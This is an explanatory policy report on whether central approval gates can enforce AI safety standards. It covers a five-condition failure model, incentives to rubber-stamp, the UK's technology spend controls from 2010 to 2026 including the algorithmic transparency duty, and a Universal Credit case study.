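# Can central approval enforce AI safety standards across many separate deployers?

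## How an approval gate works and where it can fail

An approval gate is a point at which a central body, such as a finance ministry, chief information officer or review board, must approve a system before a deployer may spend on it, deploy it or keep using it. The deployer is the department, team, firm or employee that puts the system to use. Governments and large firms use gates for purchases, software and security, and now use them for AI systems too. The gatekeeper enforces a safety requirement, such as a test for errors before launch or a person with the power to overrule the output, by withholding approval until the deployer has met it. This is simple with one deployer and one system, but when hundreds of deployers each buy, configure and update their own tools, enforcement depends on much that the gatekeeper does not see.

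### Two gates, and why organisations build them

British government departments need Treasury authority for all their spending, even within their budgets. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), a circular to the accounting officers who answer to Parliament for each department's money, repeats this old rule. The Treasury gives most of that authority in advance by setting each department a delegated authority limit, the amount it may spend without the Treasury's specific consent. The Treasury considers anything larger case by case. Spending that is novel or contentious, or that could create costs elsewhere in the public sector, needs consent whatever its size. A department must measure a project against its limit by whole-life cost, so it cannot avoid review by counting only the first year.

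Microsoft uses approval gates for AI. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a project needs a "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled more than 450 of these reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Staff may not deploy outside applications for uses on a restricted list. Neither total includes projects that should have been reviewed but were not.

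A central approval team can pool scarce specialists, hold every unit to the same standard, and stop a keen manager or supplier from shopping around for a more lenient decision. *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), a review by the Office for Value for Money, a unit working with the Treasury, recounts how the British government set up central teams of specialists in the early 2010s to deal with inefficiency, fragmentation and a lack of deep expertise in departments. Some of those teams acquired approval powers of their own. Departments complained most often of delay, which could reach weeks or months where several bodies approved in sequence. The review also reports that overlapping approvals had blurred who was answerable for a decision. Delay can affect safety too, because the longer deployers wait, the more reason they have to look for a way around the approval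 process.

### Gates on money, security, use and release

Treasury consent is an approval gate for spending, so its reviewers may never see a free AI tool. They check whether a project is lawful, affordable and worth the cost.

A security gate addresses a different risk. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this approval as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk that comes with it. The official has agreed to a set of security and privacy controls, which largely don't cover whether the system makes fair or accurate decisions about people.

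A gate that approves particular uses has to address that question. The same language model may be harmless for summarising minutes and dangerous for ranking benefit claims, so reviewers have to assess the task as well as the software. The US federal rule on high-impact AI applies to particular uses. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

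A release gate comes earlier, inside the company that makes the product. One approval there can cover thousands of deployers, but the reviewers will never meet them and have to guess how they will use the product.

Assurance is a looser term than any of these. It means checking a project against standards, with or without the power to stop it. A review body that can criticize a project in a report but cannot veto it provides assurance without operating a gate.

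### What has to go right

Suppose a deployer has a system that breaks a safety standard. Five conditions must hold before a gate stops it.

Coverage, the share of relevant systems that reach the approval gate, can be much lower than the rules imply. US law requires chief information officers to approve federal agencies' technology purchases. *IT Management* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 11,644 new technology contract actions at the Department of Veterans Affairs between March 2018 and the end of fiscal 2021. The department could show no evidence of approval for 4,513 of them, or 39%, though some approvals may have been given but not filed. When the auditors checked 26 contract actions individually, 14 lacked the documents, and offices that do not specialise in technology had managed 13 of those 14. The contracting systems had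 no automatic check to remind buyers to get approval, which suggests that not knowing about the requirement was at least as much a cause as evasion. Gaps also existed across other agencies. GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) looked at 22 agencies that had listed 78,249 technology contracts for fiscal 2016, and found another 31,493, worth $4.5 billion, that they had missed.

Classification determines which risk category a system falls into, and so how much scrutiny it gets. The applicant often makes this decision, before the experts start work. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software then directs them to a set of requirements. The company has added quality checks to this process. In Britain, the accounting officer judges whether a proposal is novel or contentious, and so needs Treasury approval. If the auditors later disagree, they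 direct the department to ask the Treasury for retrospective approval.

Detection is the chance that a review finds an existing fault. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do the job, so review becomes confirmation. The paper is an argument and gives no estimate of how common this is. Still, it sensibly proposes testing what reviewers can do instead of treating their presence as proof of oversight.

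A reviewer who finds the fault still needs stopping power, the practical ability to refuse, delay or shut down a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for AI generally, routine approval without real scrutiny protects little. The Treasury's letter shows how refusal can become impractical even when nobody overrules it. If a department names its preferred bidder before the Treasury has approved the business case, or opens negotiations without a mandate, refusal becomes expensive and embarrassing. The Treasury therefore treats these steps as commitments that need its consent.

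The last problem is drift, where a system or its use changes after approval, so that what runs is no longer what the gatekeeper approved. If a project's cost grows past the limit, the department must go back to the Treasury for consent to the whole amount, including what it has already spent. A department can track cost because it is a single number. An AI system's behaviour is harder to track, because it may shift when the supplier updates the model, when staff connect it to new data, or as it builds up memory in use. Microsoft describes a move from one-time assessment towards continuous governance.

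### The arithmetic

Since all five conditions must hold, their rates multiply:

share of unsafe systems stopped = coverage × classification × detection × stopping power × absence of drift

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the gate stops 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of unsafe systems and lets through roughly four in ten. If the success rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the share stopped falls to about 36%. To stop 90% of unsafe systems with five equally reliable steps, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

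These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation helps show which improvements would matter most. In the 36% example, perfect reviewers (detection raised from 0.8 to 1) would increase the total only to 45%. Raising classification from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase it slightly more, to 47%, and would probably cost less.

Real steps are not independent. Multiplying the rates would be exact if an auditor measured each one only on the unsafe systems for which the earlier steps had worked. If each rate is instead measured separately over all unsafe systems, the total can fall anywhere in a wide range. It can be as high as the weakest single rate (90% in the first example and 70% in the second) if the same systems cause the failures at every step, and as low as 50% and 10% if each step fails on different systems. A well-staffed gate probably does several steps well at once, which raises the total.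 But deployers have the most reason to avoid the gate with the systems least likely to pass, so coverage may be 90% for all systems and much lower for the unsafe ones. Resubmission also makes the gate less effective. If each review is a fresh look, a reviewer who misses a given fault one time in five has about a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three attempts.

Political scientists have used the same calculation to study whether government programmes succeed. Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the probabilities of each approval that a federal programme needs, and the product was so low that it was hard to explain how any programme succeeded. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) tests how sensitive that result is and examines the evidence for the probabilities. An earlier revision of the model had already relaxed the assumption that the approvals are independent. The calculation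 for safety gates deserves the same suspicion when used as a forecast.

### Who has the information

A gatekeeper's ability to detect problems and stop deployments depends on what it knows, which is usually less than the deployer knows. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

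In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one, and a superior can also put effort into learning about them. If the superior learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she does best to accept the proposal, because a blind choice could be worse and the subordinate's aims overlap at least partly with hers. If E is the chance that the superior is informed and e is the chance that the subordinate is, she makes the real decision in a share E of cases and rubber-stamps the proposal in a share (1 − E)e. Suppose the superior is a gatekeeper with E at 0.2 and the subordinate is a deployer with e at 0.9. The gatekeeper formally decides every case, but she makes the real decision in 20% of them and rubber-stamps 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough to proceed.

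How hard she looks follows from a condition that balances benefit against effort:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here B is what she would gain from her preferred project, α is the share of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project, and g′(E) is the added burden of investigating a little more. She investigates more when the stakes are high and less when she trusts the subordinate. Overload increases the burden, so she investigates less. As an example of such a workload, the Office for Value for Money estimated that the Chief Secretary to the British Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending, had to consider about 200 approvals of under £1 million each in one year. Urgent projects also get only a cursory check, because they lose value quickly.

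The subordinate makes things worse by withholding information. The more he tells his superior, the more likely she is to know enough to overrule him, so when their aims differ enough, he is better off keeping what he knows to himself. A deployer who wants to launch on Monday has the same incentive when filling in the risk questionnaire.

Aghion and Tirole mention a way to avoid rubber-stamping, but only in a footnote. Complete rubber-stamping assumes that the superior would rather have a poor project than none. If one of the options would do her real harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out, provided she can verify that evidence. A safety gate ought to work the same way. A reviewer with no access to a model's inner workings can still refuse approval until credible test results arrive. How well this works depends on whether she can check the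 results, which is doubtful when the deployer designed and ran the tests.

Aghion and Tirole also warn that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because subordinates who expect a refusal do not ask. If a gate almost never refuses, its reviewers may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or the gate may be deterring people from submitting bad ones.

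### Routes round the gate

Deployers have many ways past a gate, several of them entirely within the rules.

- A deployer can stay under a threshold by splitting or pricing a purchase so that it falls below the amount at which central approval begins.
- It can fail to declare the system, whether on purpose or because nobody realised that the purchase counted.
- Reclassification moves a system into a lower risk category, which removes the stricter requirements.
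- Calling the system a pilot brings it under the lighter rules for small trials, and the trial may then grow or never end.
- A waiver is formal permission to skip a requirement in a particular case.
- Approval after the fact means approving a system because it is already too widely used to refuse.
- An AI feature can arrive inside an approved product when the supplier adds it to software that the organisation cleared long ago.
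- An employee can use a personal account, the plainest form of shadow AI, which means AI tools that staff use for work without their organisation's approval.
- A minister or chief executive can override the gatekeeper from above and order the unit to go ahead.

Thresholds, silence and personal accounts reduce the gate's coverage. Reclassification and the pilot label make classification less accurate, and adding a feature is a form of drift. The other failures take away the gate's power to stop a deployment.

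Some of these routes exist because a rigid gate would also do harm. *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook revised with the HM Treasury letter, allows retrospective consent if the Treasury would have agreed to the spending at the proper time, unless legislation requires consent. An accounting officer who cannot reconcile a minister's wishes with the spending standards must ask for written instructions before proceeding, which leaves a record of who decided. *Spending in a Crisis*, UK guidance on urgent expenditure, lists both retrospective approvals and ministerial directions among its tools, but departments can use the same procedures when the emergency is only an excuse.

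Approval after the fact has another drawback, which Aghion and Tirole's model makes precise. If a subordinate may start without permission and his superior can only reverse him later at a loss, she steps in only when letting him continue would bring a greater loss. Faults that would have justified refusing a system before launch then stay in place, because each one seems less harmful than removing the system.

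## Britain's central approval of technology spending, 2010 to 2026

For nearly sixteen years, British government departments needed central approval for technology spending above certain thresholds, even when the money was already in their budgets. The Coalition government introduced this requirement in June 2010, a month after taking office, as one of several controls on spending during a fiscal crisis. The Treasury removed it on 1 April 2026. Reviewers checked value for money and digital standards, and in the last fourteen months they also checked whether departments published information about their algorithms.

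### Why the controls began, and how departments got round them

In 2020 the government asked Francis Maude, who had run the controls as Cabinet Office minister until 2015, to review how the system was working. His *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls* (2021) is the fullest defence of the controls. It argues that finance ministries check that a budget covers an item and that its benefits exceed its costs, then lose interest in how the department spends the money. The centre also depends on technical advice that comes up through each department's leaders, who may have skewed it towards what they already want. Maude therefore wanted small teams of experts outside the Treasury, with the power to refuse a purchase just before a department committed to it. He thought advice alone would not be enough, because departments listen more closely to an adviser who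 can stop them.

The early technology control came with four "red lines". No IT contract could cost more than £100 million over its lifetime, departments could not extend existing contracts, a supplier could not both integrate a public body's systems and provide services to that body, and no hosting contract could last more than two years. A reviewer could check all four by reading the paperwork. AI safety requirements are rarely so easy to check, because a reviewer cannot tell from a contract how often a system will be wrong about the people it assesses.

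The controls loosened after Maude left. In April 2016 the centre began reviewing some departments' plans each quarter, using a list of upcoming projects known as a pipeline. Joining was voluntary, and four years later many departments still had not done so. Maude suspects that departments took the change to mean case-by-case control was ending, and that compliance fell as a result. Thresholds rose repeatedly and never fell, and many public bodies obtained exemptions.

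Maude reports that by 2020 departments had learned to game the system. Some submitted requests after they had committed the money, some submitted them so late that a minister could hardly refuse, and some split projects into pieces small enough to escape review. Maude gives no counts and names no departments, and he had a stake in the matter because he had built the system and wanted it made tougher. But his complaint about late requests has some weight, because he had been the minister who received them.

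He proposed treating any breach, including a breach of the spirit of the rules, as a disciplinary matter for the official responsible. He also wanted the government to report breaches to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. But enforcing a rule against slicing depends on someone noticing it, and the people best placed to notice usually work in the department doing the slicing.

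Maude also thought officials were evasive about what the controls were. He saw an internal document in which they planned to assure departments that the controls did not affect their operational independence. He calls this untrue, because a central power to decide how a department spends its money limits its independence. A central veto does raise a constitutional problem, since it splits the responsibility that accounting officers owe to Parliament. In 2025 the Office for Value for Money made this one of its arguments for removing the vetoes.

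### How a case moved through version 6

The government introduced Version 6, the last version of its technology spending control, in 2024. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) ran it until early 2025, when the office became part of the Government Digital Service (GDS). According to the CDDO's *Understanding the new Digital and Technology Spend controls* (2024), earlier versions had treated all cases similarly, whatever their risk, but the new one would reserve the closest attention for risky and expensive projects.

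Under the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, a department needed approval before it committed more than £100,000 to a public-facing service or more than £1 million to other technology. For the cryptographic systems that protect sensitive information, the threshold was zero. The thresholds applied to whole-life cost, so a department had to submit even a request below the threshold if the project could eventually exceed it. The department also had to return with the business case, before going to market, before awarding the contract and at each phase of development.

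The official making the request answered a set of questions in an online service, which calculated a risk rating of high, medium or low. The questions, from the Government Digital Service's *Risk and Importance Framework*, covered cost, the number of transactions, vulnerable users, past failed assessments, whether the project was a response to a crisis, and AI. The answer on AI was yes if AI played a significant part in decisions, including by making recommendations, if it needed training on specific data, or if AI features were a key reason for the purchase. The highest-rated answer set the rating for the whole case, so a yes on AI was enough to lift a cheap purchase out of the low category. Cost alone would seldom have done so, because a contract for ordinary software licences counted as low on value up to £20 million.

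A case's risk rating determined who reviewed it. GDS had no further role in low-risk cases, which the department could approve itself. GDS helped review medium-risk cases unless it had granted the department "earned autonomy", which let organisations with strong assurance teams approve medium-risk spending themselves. Departments always had to consult GDS on high-risk cases.

Reviewers then gave the case an assurance rating. "Assure" meant that they had no concerns, "monitor" that the project had problems to fix, and "control" that it was novel, complex or contentious and needed more scrutiny. GDS aimed to respond within 28 calendar days, but the 28 days began only when it had enough information and paused whenever it asked a question. The outcome was approval, approval with conditions or rejection, and a department could rework and resubmit a rejected case. Cabinet Office ministers could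 decide the riskiest or most contentious cases themselves.

Automatic rating treated similar cases more consistently, but it relied on the applicant's answers. An official who misread the AI question, or answered it optimistically, could send a project down the low-risk route, where GDS would not look at it. Earned autonomy reduced central scrutiny of medium-risk cases too. Maude had opposed earned autonomy in 2020, arguing that standards slip without central oversight and that a purchase that suits one department may not suit the rest of government. The Central Digital and Data Office replied, in effect, that its staff could examine the riskiest cases more thoroughly if they did not have to handle everything else.

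At least one department, the environment department Defra, planned to move further from prior approval. According to its undated guidance, *Spend control*, regular reviews inside delivery groups will replace approval at each phase of a project. The groups must record spending within two weeks of committing it. These records can inform later decisions, but they come too late for anyone to refuse the spending.

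### What the evaluations measured

The Digital Economy Council, an advisory group, published *Organising for Digital Delivery* in 2021. The report estimates that the government's central digital work produced financial benefits of £2.3 billion over the four years of the 2015 spending review, mostly from the spending controls and pooled buying. It does not explain the calculation or give separate figures for the two. If the estimate is right, the benefit averaged about £575 million a year, equal to 12% of what central government spent on technology in 2019.

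Savings like these depend on a guess about what a department would have spent without the control. If a department asks for £10 million and reviewers approve £7 million, the saving is £3 million only if the department would otherwise have spent the full £10 million. A department that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Maude reports that from 2010–11 to 2015–16 the government counted and published its savings by a method that stood up to outside scrutiny, and he calls stopping a grave mistake. The £2.3 billion covers the years after the government stopped.

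Neither set of figures shows whether the approved systems worked well or treated people fairly, and it would have been hard to find out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that the public sector had no consistent measures of digital performance. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (March 2025) found that most business cases for digital projects included no agreed measures of outcomes.

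Senior departmental officials had mixed views of central review. In a McKinsey survey in late 2018, departments' most senior officials expressed less confidence in GDS than in any other central function. Yet the departmental digital chiefs who spoke to the Digital Economy Council said they would welcome strong central assurance. Those who had come from outside government were surprised, and somewhat disappointed, not to find it.

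The drawbacks of the controls were easier to document. The Office for Value for Money describes eight linked programmes to modernise HMRC, the tax authority, which together went through up to 40 central approval and assurance points. They needed the agreement of three ministers in different departments, as well as the minister responsible for HMRC. One programme waited at least two months to award a contract after finishing negotiations with its supplier. The Office expected its reforms to cut the 40 points to two. At the housing ministry, a low spending limit meant that 94% of activity needed Treasury approval in 2023–24, often adding six weeks or more, and the Office found no evidence that the extra control added value. Waiting is also risky because departments may have to keep obsolete systems running until they can pay for new ones.

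Departments themselves created some of the burden. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites processes that sent a £90 licence to a digital and technology assurance board. People who spoke to HM Treasury about small changes to existing programmes often thought their own department's checks were excessive, and blamed these more than any Treasury or GDS rule. They also complained that the detail required in business cases could be onerous, or even prohibitive, for experimental projects such as those using generative AI.

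### What a 79% approval rate can show

GDS received about 2,400 cases from January to October 2025, or roughly 12 each working day, according to the Office for Value for Money. Officials approved about 1,900 of them (79%) without conditions, and approved 757 in a day or less.

These figures can make the gate look almost useless, since a team that clears so many cases within a day is probably learning little about each one. The Office attributes the quick approvals to checks departments had already done. It calls the arrangement a "double tick", in which experts in a department approve spending and then experts in the same field at the centre approve it again. Its starkest example is a separate control on contractors who charge more than £1,000 a day. In 2024 the Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests it received, and its only intervention was to ask for more information about some of them.

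Defenders of central approval can reply with Aghion and Tirole's point that people do not ask when they expect a refusal. Departments may also have learned the rules and improved their proposals to meet the standards before submitting them. Similarly, the 246 approvals may understate the control's effect, since it may have discouraged managers from asking for expensive contractors.

The 79% figure does not show how strictly officials reviewed risky projects, because it combines them with routine ones. Suppose four in five cases were routine and officials approved 95% of these without conditions. To reach 79% overall, they would have approved only 15% of the riskier cases without conditions, and rejected or attached conditions to the rest. Review would then have been a substantial check on risky projects. But the total would also be 79% if they had approved 79% of each group without conditions.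 The Office does not give separate rates for risky and routine cases, or divide the other 500 or so cases into conditional approvals, rejections and cases still awaiting a decision.

Version 6 was also meant to get routine cases approved quickly, so the 757 fast decisions are partly a sign that the triage was working.

It is harder to explain why the departments' own checks were good enough to make a second approval by GDS redundant. The Office points out that departments had hired, trained and accredited more specialists since the early 2010s, and those specialists would remain without central approval. But version 6 also required a department to set up an assurance board to use the process, and the board's members knew that GDS could reject their cases. They may have been diligent partly because of the central approval that the Office wanted to remove.

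The online service recorded cases in a standard form, so analysts could have compared drafts with final submissions or counted the proposals that departments withdrew. They could also have sent a random sample of low-risk cases for full review to see how many faults the quick route missed. Without such tests, the approval figures suggest that central review of routine purchases added little, but they provide almost no evidence of its effect on risky ones.

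### A duty to publish records about algorithms

In February 2025 the government added an AI requirement, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to the "strategic commitments" against which reviewers checked spending requests (*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, 2025). The ATRS is a template that public bodies use to publish what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it, what data it relies on and what risks it carries. It was voluntary from November 2021 and became mandatory for central government in 2024. The commitment covered tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly.

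PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that buyers had to publish a record to comply with the controls. A department could also comply by showing how it planned to publish one later, and had to explain how it was meeting the commitment only if its case was high-risk or had a "control" rating. Answering no did not lead to automatic rejection, although the Central Digital and Data Office had written in 2024 that missing a commitment made a case contentious and could be a reason to refuse it. The duty covered only openness, so a department could comply in full by publishing an accurate record of an unreliable tool.

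Publication did increase. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. By 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

It is unclear how much the spending gate contributed, but other efforts were clearly important. Most of the 12 months that produced those 53 records came before the duty was added to the controls. GDS had been introducing the mandate in phases since March 2024, asking each organisation to map its algorithmic tools and publish a record for every one in scope. In the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for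 adoption at GDS, explains that teams do not submit records immediately just because someone agreed to it in a meeting. Her team therefore approached departments first and other public bodies later. According to *Working in the open*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, a campaign of support sessions for public bodies began in July 2025, and by the end of the year departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March.

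Spending approval could not have done this work alone, because it applies only when a department asks for money. It misses tools that are already running and tools that cost too little to need approval. Mapping can find both kinds, but it relies on departments to look for their own tools and declare them. The end-of-year target covered only the tools departments had identified, and it left out arm's-length bodies, the public agencies that work at some distance from ministers. The published records also include some from councils and devolved administrations, which the mandate does not cover. The total of 125 records therefore cannot show what share of relevant tools the public can read about.

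### What replaced the gate in April 2026

The Government Digital Service's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026) replaced version 6 on 1 April 2026. Departments now approve their own technology spending unless the Treasury's general rules require its consent. In those cases, GDS supports the decision. The delegated authority limits are far higher than the old thresholds. In November 2025, the limits for day-to-day spending ranged from £15 million at the Treasury to £800 million at the Ministry of Defence, and the government planned to raise most departments' limits.

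Departments must still list technology projects worth more than £5 million over their whole life on a central pipeline, which GDS and the Treasury can see. GDS uses the list to find risky projects and offer help or challenge. Under the Central Digital and Data Office's earlier *Digital and technology spend controls version 5*, the pipeline had no threshold, so that reviewers could spot cheap projects that were unusually complex or risky. The new pipeline service asks only for high-level information about each project, so the central form no longer includes the long list of risk questions, one of which was about AI.

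The AI duties remain as items on a checklist for departments' own reviewers, who should check that AI projects follow the government's AI guidance and that teams meet the transparency standard. GDS expects departments to make approval depend on the results of assurance, but does not require it. The separate mandate to publish records still applies, but for most projects no central official can now withhold funding until a department complies.

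AI spending can still need Treasury approval if it counts as novel. The Government Digital Service gives the example of an organisation that uses AI without in-house expertise in implementing it. Checking for novelty might catch a department's first AI purchase, but it could easily miss the tenth project of a department with its own AI team, even if that project posed a greater risk to the public.

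GDS warns in the Playbook that delivery teams may think the end of the central controls also removes the need for their own department's assurance. Maude suspected that departments made a similar mistake after 2016, taking a partial loosening of the controls to mean that the whole system was ending. GDS recommends that each department set a clear process for adding projects to the pipeline and publish an intranet page that staff can find by searching for "Digital and Technology Assurance".

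Practice may vary widely between departments, as the Playbook's examples show. The Ministry of Justice's digital team has designed a process with three gateways, the last of which is continuous. HMRC was considering collecting projects from a committee that discusses them before they have even an outline business case. GDS accepts that departments' processes will differ, so the same AI tool could face repeated checks in one department and very little scrutiny in another.

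The Treasury can still sanction a department that performs poorly or fails to meet its new obligations. It can temporarily bring back some controls, notify Parliament and, in the worst cases, reopen the department's budget settlement. The Office for Value for Money expects the reforms to cut the number of spending decisions reaching the Chief Secretary to the Treasury by about 55%, leaving more time for large risks. But sanctions work only if the Treasury notices these failures, and a project worth less than £5 million does not have to appear on the pipeline.

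### Two thousand AI licences

A department that bought 2,000 licences for an AI assistant at £20 a month each would spend 2,000 × £20 × 12 = £480,000 a year, or £1.44 million over three years.

| How the department counts | Sum | Approval threshold until March 2026 (£1 million) | Pipeline threshold from April 2026 (£5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £480,000 | Below | Below |
| Three years | £1,440,000 | Above | Below |
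| Three years, split equally between three teams | £480,000 each | Below | Below |

Under the old rules, a department that looked only at the first year would have thought itself exempt. The whole-life rule prevented this if the department admitted it would keep the licences. The department would then have answered yes to the AI question, because it was buying the licences for their AI features. GDS would have taken part in the review unless the department had earned autonomy for a case of that rating. If the assistant had been part of a public-facing service, the £100,000 threshold would have applied, and even one year's cost would have exceeded it.

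If three teams had each bought a third of the licences, each purchase would have been below £1 million. Maude describes splitting purchases like this as a way to avoid scrutiny, but it could also happen innocently if the teams never spoke to each other.

Since April 2026 the purchase has been below the central threshold however the department calculates its value. The department would have to buy nearly 7,000 licences over three years to reach £5 million. Unless the purchase counts as novel or contentious, the department decides alone. The price is also no guide to how staff will use the tool.

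Falling prices weaken any threshold set in money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI use that costs £5 million now would cost about £385,000 in a year and £30,000 in two years, dropping below even the old £100,000 threshold after about 18 months. To keep catching the same capability, the Treasury would have to cut its £5 million threshold about 13-fold every year.

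Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of using models, but government projects also pay for staff, data, integration and contractors, so real budgets will fall more slowly. If model use accounted for £1.5 million of a £5 million project, a 13-fold fall in its cost would reduce the total only to about £3.6 million. Departments may also spend what they save on more or better AI. Suppliers may keep the price of a licence the same and provide a stronger model. The 2,000 licences would then still cost £480,000 a year, but staff could give the assistant harder and more consequential tasks, and the accounts would not show the change.

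A test based on what the AI does would not erode in this way. Version 6's AI question included such a test, which did not depend on price, but departments had to answer it only for spending already large enough to need approval.

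## Universal Credit: a failing programme under central review

Universal Credit was far too big to fall below a spending threshold. It was the Coalition government's main welfare reform, and was meant to replace six means-tested benefits, which cost £67 billion in 2012–13, with a single payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) planned to spend £2.4 billion on introducing it by 2023, with new claims starting in October 2013 and every existing claimant moved across by October 2017. Central reviewers raised serious concerns in November 2011, but the government did not pause the programme until February 2013.

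### The three central checks

The Treasury controlled the programme's overall funding, and the Cabinet Office had to approve its IT spending under controls that Francis Maude then ran. The Major Projects Authority (MPA), a new Cabinet Office body, provided a third check by putting large projects through compulsory reviews. A panel of senior Treasury and Cabinet Office officials read its reports, made recommendations to the department and advised two ministers, the chief secretary to the Treasury and the minister for the Cabinet Office. The MPA's role was assurance, and it relied on ministers to stop a project.

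The MPA was still getting started when Universal Credit began. The programme therefore never had the "starting gate" review that the new system would have required, as Timmins (2026) points out in *From disaster to completion*, a history for the Institute for Government think tank. An early review might have questioned the timetable. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), the audit that made the programme's troubles public, records DWP's estimate that its usual method of settling the policy before writing the software could not deliver until April 2015. DWP aimed for October 2013 anyway and could not explain to the auditors how it had chosen the date. To meet it, the department turned to "agile" development, in which teams write and test software in short cycles while the requirements are still changing. It had never tried this on a programme that large.

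### Fifteen months of warnings

The MPA graded its recommendations by seriousness. Its grades for four of its five main concerns rose with each review:

| Concern | November 2011 | May 2012 | February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the finished service would work | High | Critical | Urgent |
| Security | High | Critical | Urgent |
| Skills and capacity | High | Critical | Urgent |
| Control over suppliers and spending | Medium | Critical | Urgent |

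Earlier reports had also raised the fifth concern, governance. The National Audit Office traces many of the problems to the first concern, that DWP had no detailed description of how Universal Credit would work. Without one, DWP could not decide what security claimants' online transactions needed or measure its progress.

DWP kept spending after the first warnings. The Treasury had agreed an initial outline case in July 2011, as its official Sharon White later told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. DWP's December 2012 plan put investment at £103 million in 2011–12 and £318 million in 2012–13, so about three-quarters of the money invested before the pause fell in a financial year that began five months after those warnings. DWP carried out most of its reviewers' recommendations until April 2012, but its response then deteriorated sharply. By January 2013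 it had failed to fully implement 67% of the recommendations that the MPA and its own internal auditors had made in 2012.

The Cabinet Office did reject one request, a £55 million proposal for hardware and networks in October 2012, because DWP had no clear strategic plan and the design was needlessly elaborate for a pilot. It later accepted DWP's minimal £2 million version. The approval gate worked as intended, but it covered only one purchase, and the pilot's start date stayed at April 2013. DWP could not finish operational testing before the first claimants used the system, so it completed the testing while the service was live.

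In January 2013 the MPA began a two-week review that included a visit to Warrington, where much of the software team worked. Its panel of officials then recommended an immediate pause. In February ministers and officials from the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and DWP met, and the government stopped funding development. David Pitchford, the MPA's chief executive, took over the programme for a 13-week "reset". A small team from the Government Digital Service started building a replacement system from scratch.

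DWP instead attributes the reset to the sudden death in December 2012 of the official in charge, and believes it had already taken significant steps to fix the programme that autumn. His death may well have affected the timing, but the MPA had been raising the same concerns since 2011.

### The cost, and the conditions the Treasury set

The pilot opened in April 2013 at one site instead of four, and accepted only the simplest claims, from single, childless people looking for work. That November, ministers had to decide what to do with the old software. Maude wanted to scrap it and use only the replacement. DWP wanted to run both, expanding the old system slowly to learn how claimants and staff behaved, and its plan won.

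DWP wrote off £40 million of the old systems. It could use another £91 million of them only until the replacement was ready, so it cut their accounting life from 15 years to five at most. Together they make up two-thirds of the £196 million of IT assets that DWP had spent £303 million to create. Its first estimate of the write-off, £34 million, came from its suppliers' assessment of their own work.

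The Treasury was stricter after the reset. It released money in small increments and withheld approval of the business case that DWP submitted in February 2014, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014). The Treasury wanted a more detailed model of the finished service, more realistic plans for moving claimants, and a contingency plan in case the new digital system failed. DWP extended the timetable by two years, and the Treasury approved the case in September.

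Two months later the National Audit Office found that work on these requirements was incomplete and that DWP still had no plan for the failure of the digital system. The MPA had recommended approval after a review that did not cover that system. DWP had spent £193 million between December 2013 and October 2014, including £93 million on the old service and £8 million on developing the new one. The Treasury's refusal had produced a safer timetable, but the Treasury gave up its bargaining power before DWP had met the other conditions.

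The programme did recover. In March 2025 it received its first green rating, which means successful delivery looks highly likely. The last claimants were due to move to Universal Credit in 2026, about nine years late.

### Which condition failed

Universal Credit was mostly classified correctly and covered by central review. DWP described the work in 2010 as an IT development of "moderate scale", but the programme was still on the government's list of major projects and went through repeated central reviews.

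The MPA identified the main weaknesses early, in November 2011, but detection was incomplete. Its standard review relied on documents and interviews with senior staff. At Warrington the reviewers interviewed people one to one and promised not to attribute what they said. Tom Loosemore, who led the visit, told Timmins that people burst into tears of relief, and that a young employee of a supplier called the system "a complete security disaster". Loosemore is hardly a neutral source, because he was a key member of the team that built the replacement, but several reviews in 2012 had already raised security concerns. The visit seems to have turned a list of serious recommendations into a conviction that the programme could not launch as planned.

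DWP's internal reporting had made this harder to see. The department had ring-fenced the programme team and given it considerable independence, and reviewers in mid-2012 found a "fortress" mentality and a culture of "good news" that stifled challenge. The programme board could see how much IT activity was under way but not what the money had achieved, so it relied on outside reviews, which were too infrequent to make up for this. Fifty different people attended the board as core members during 2012. Ministers approved contracts without enough information to judge their value.

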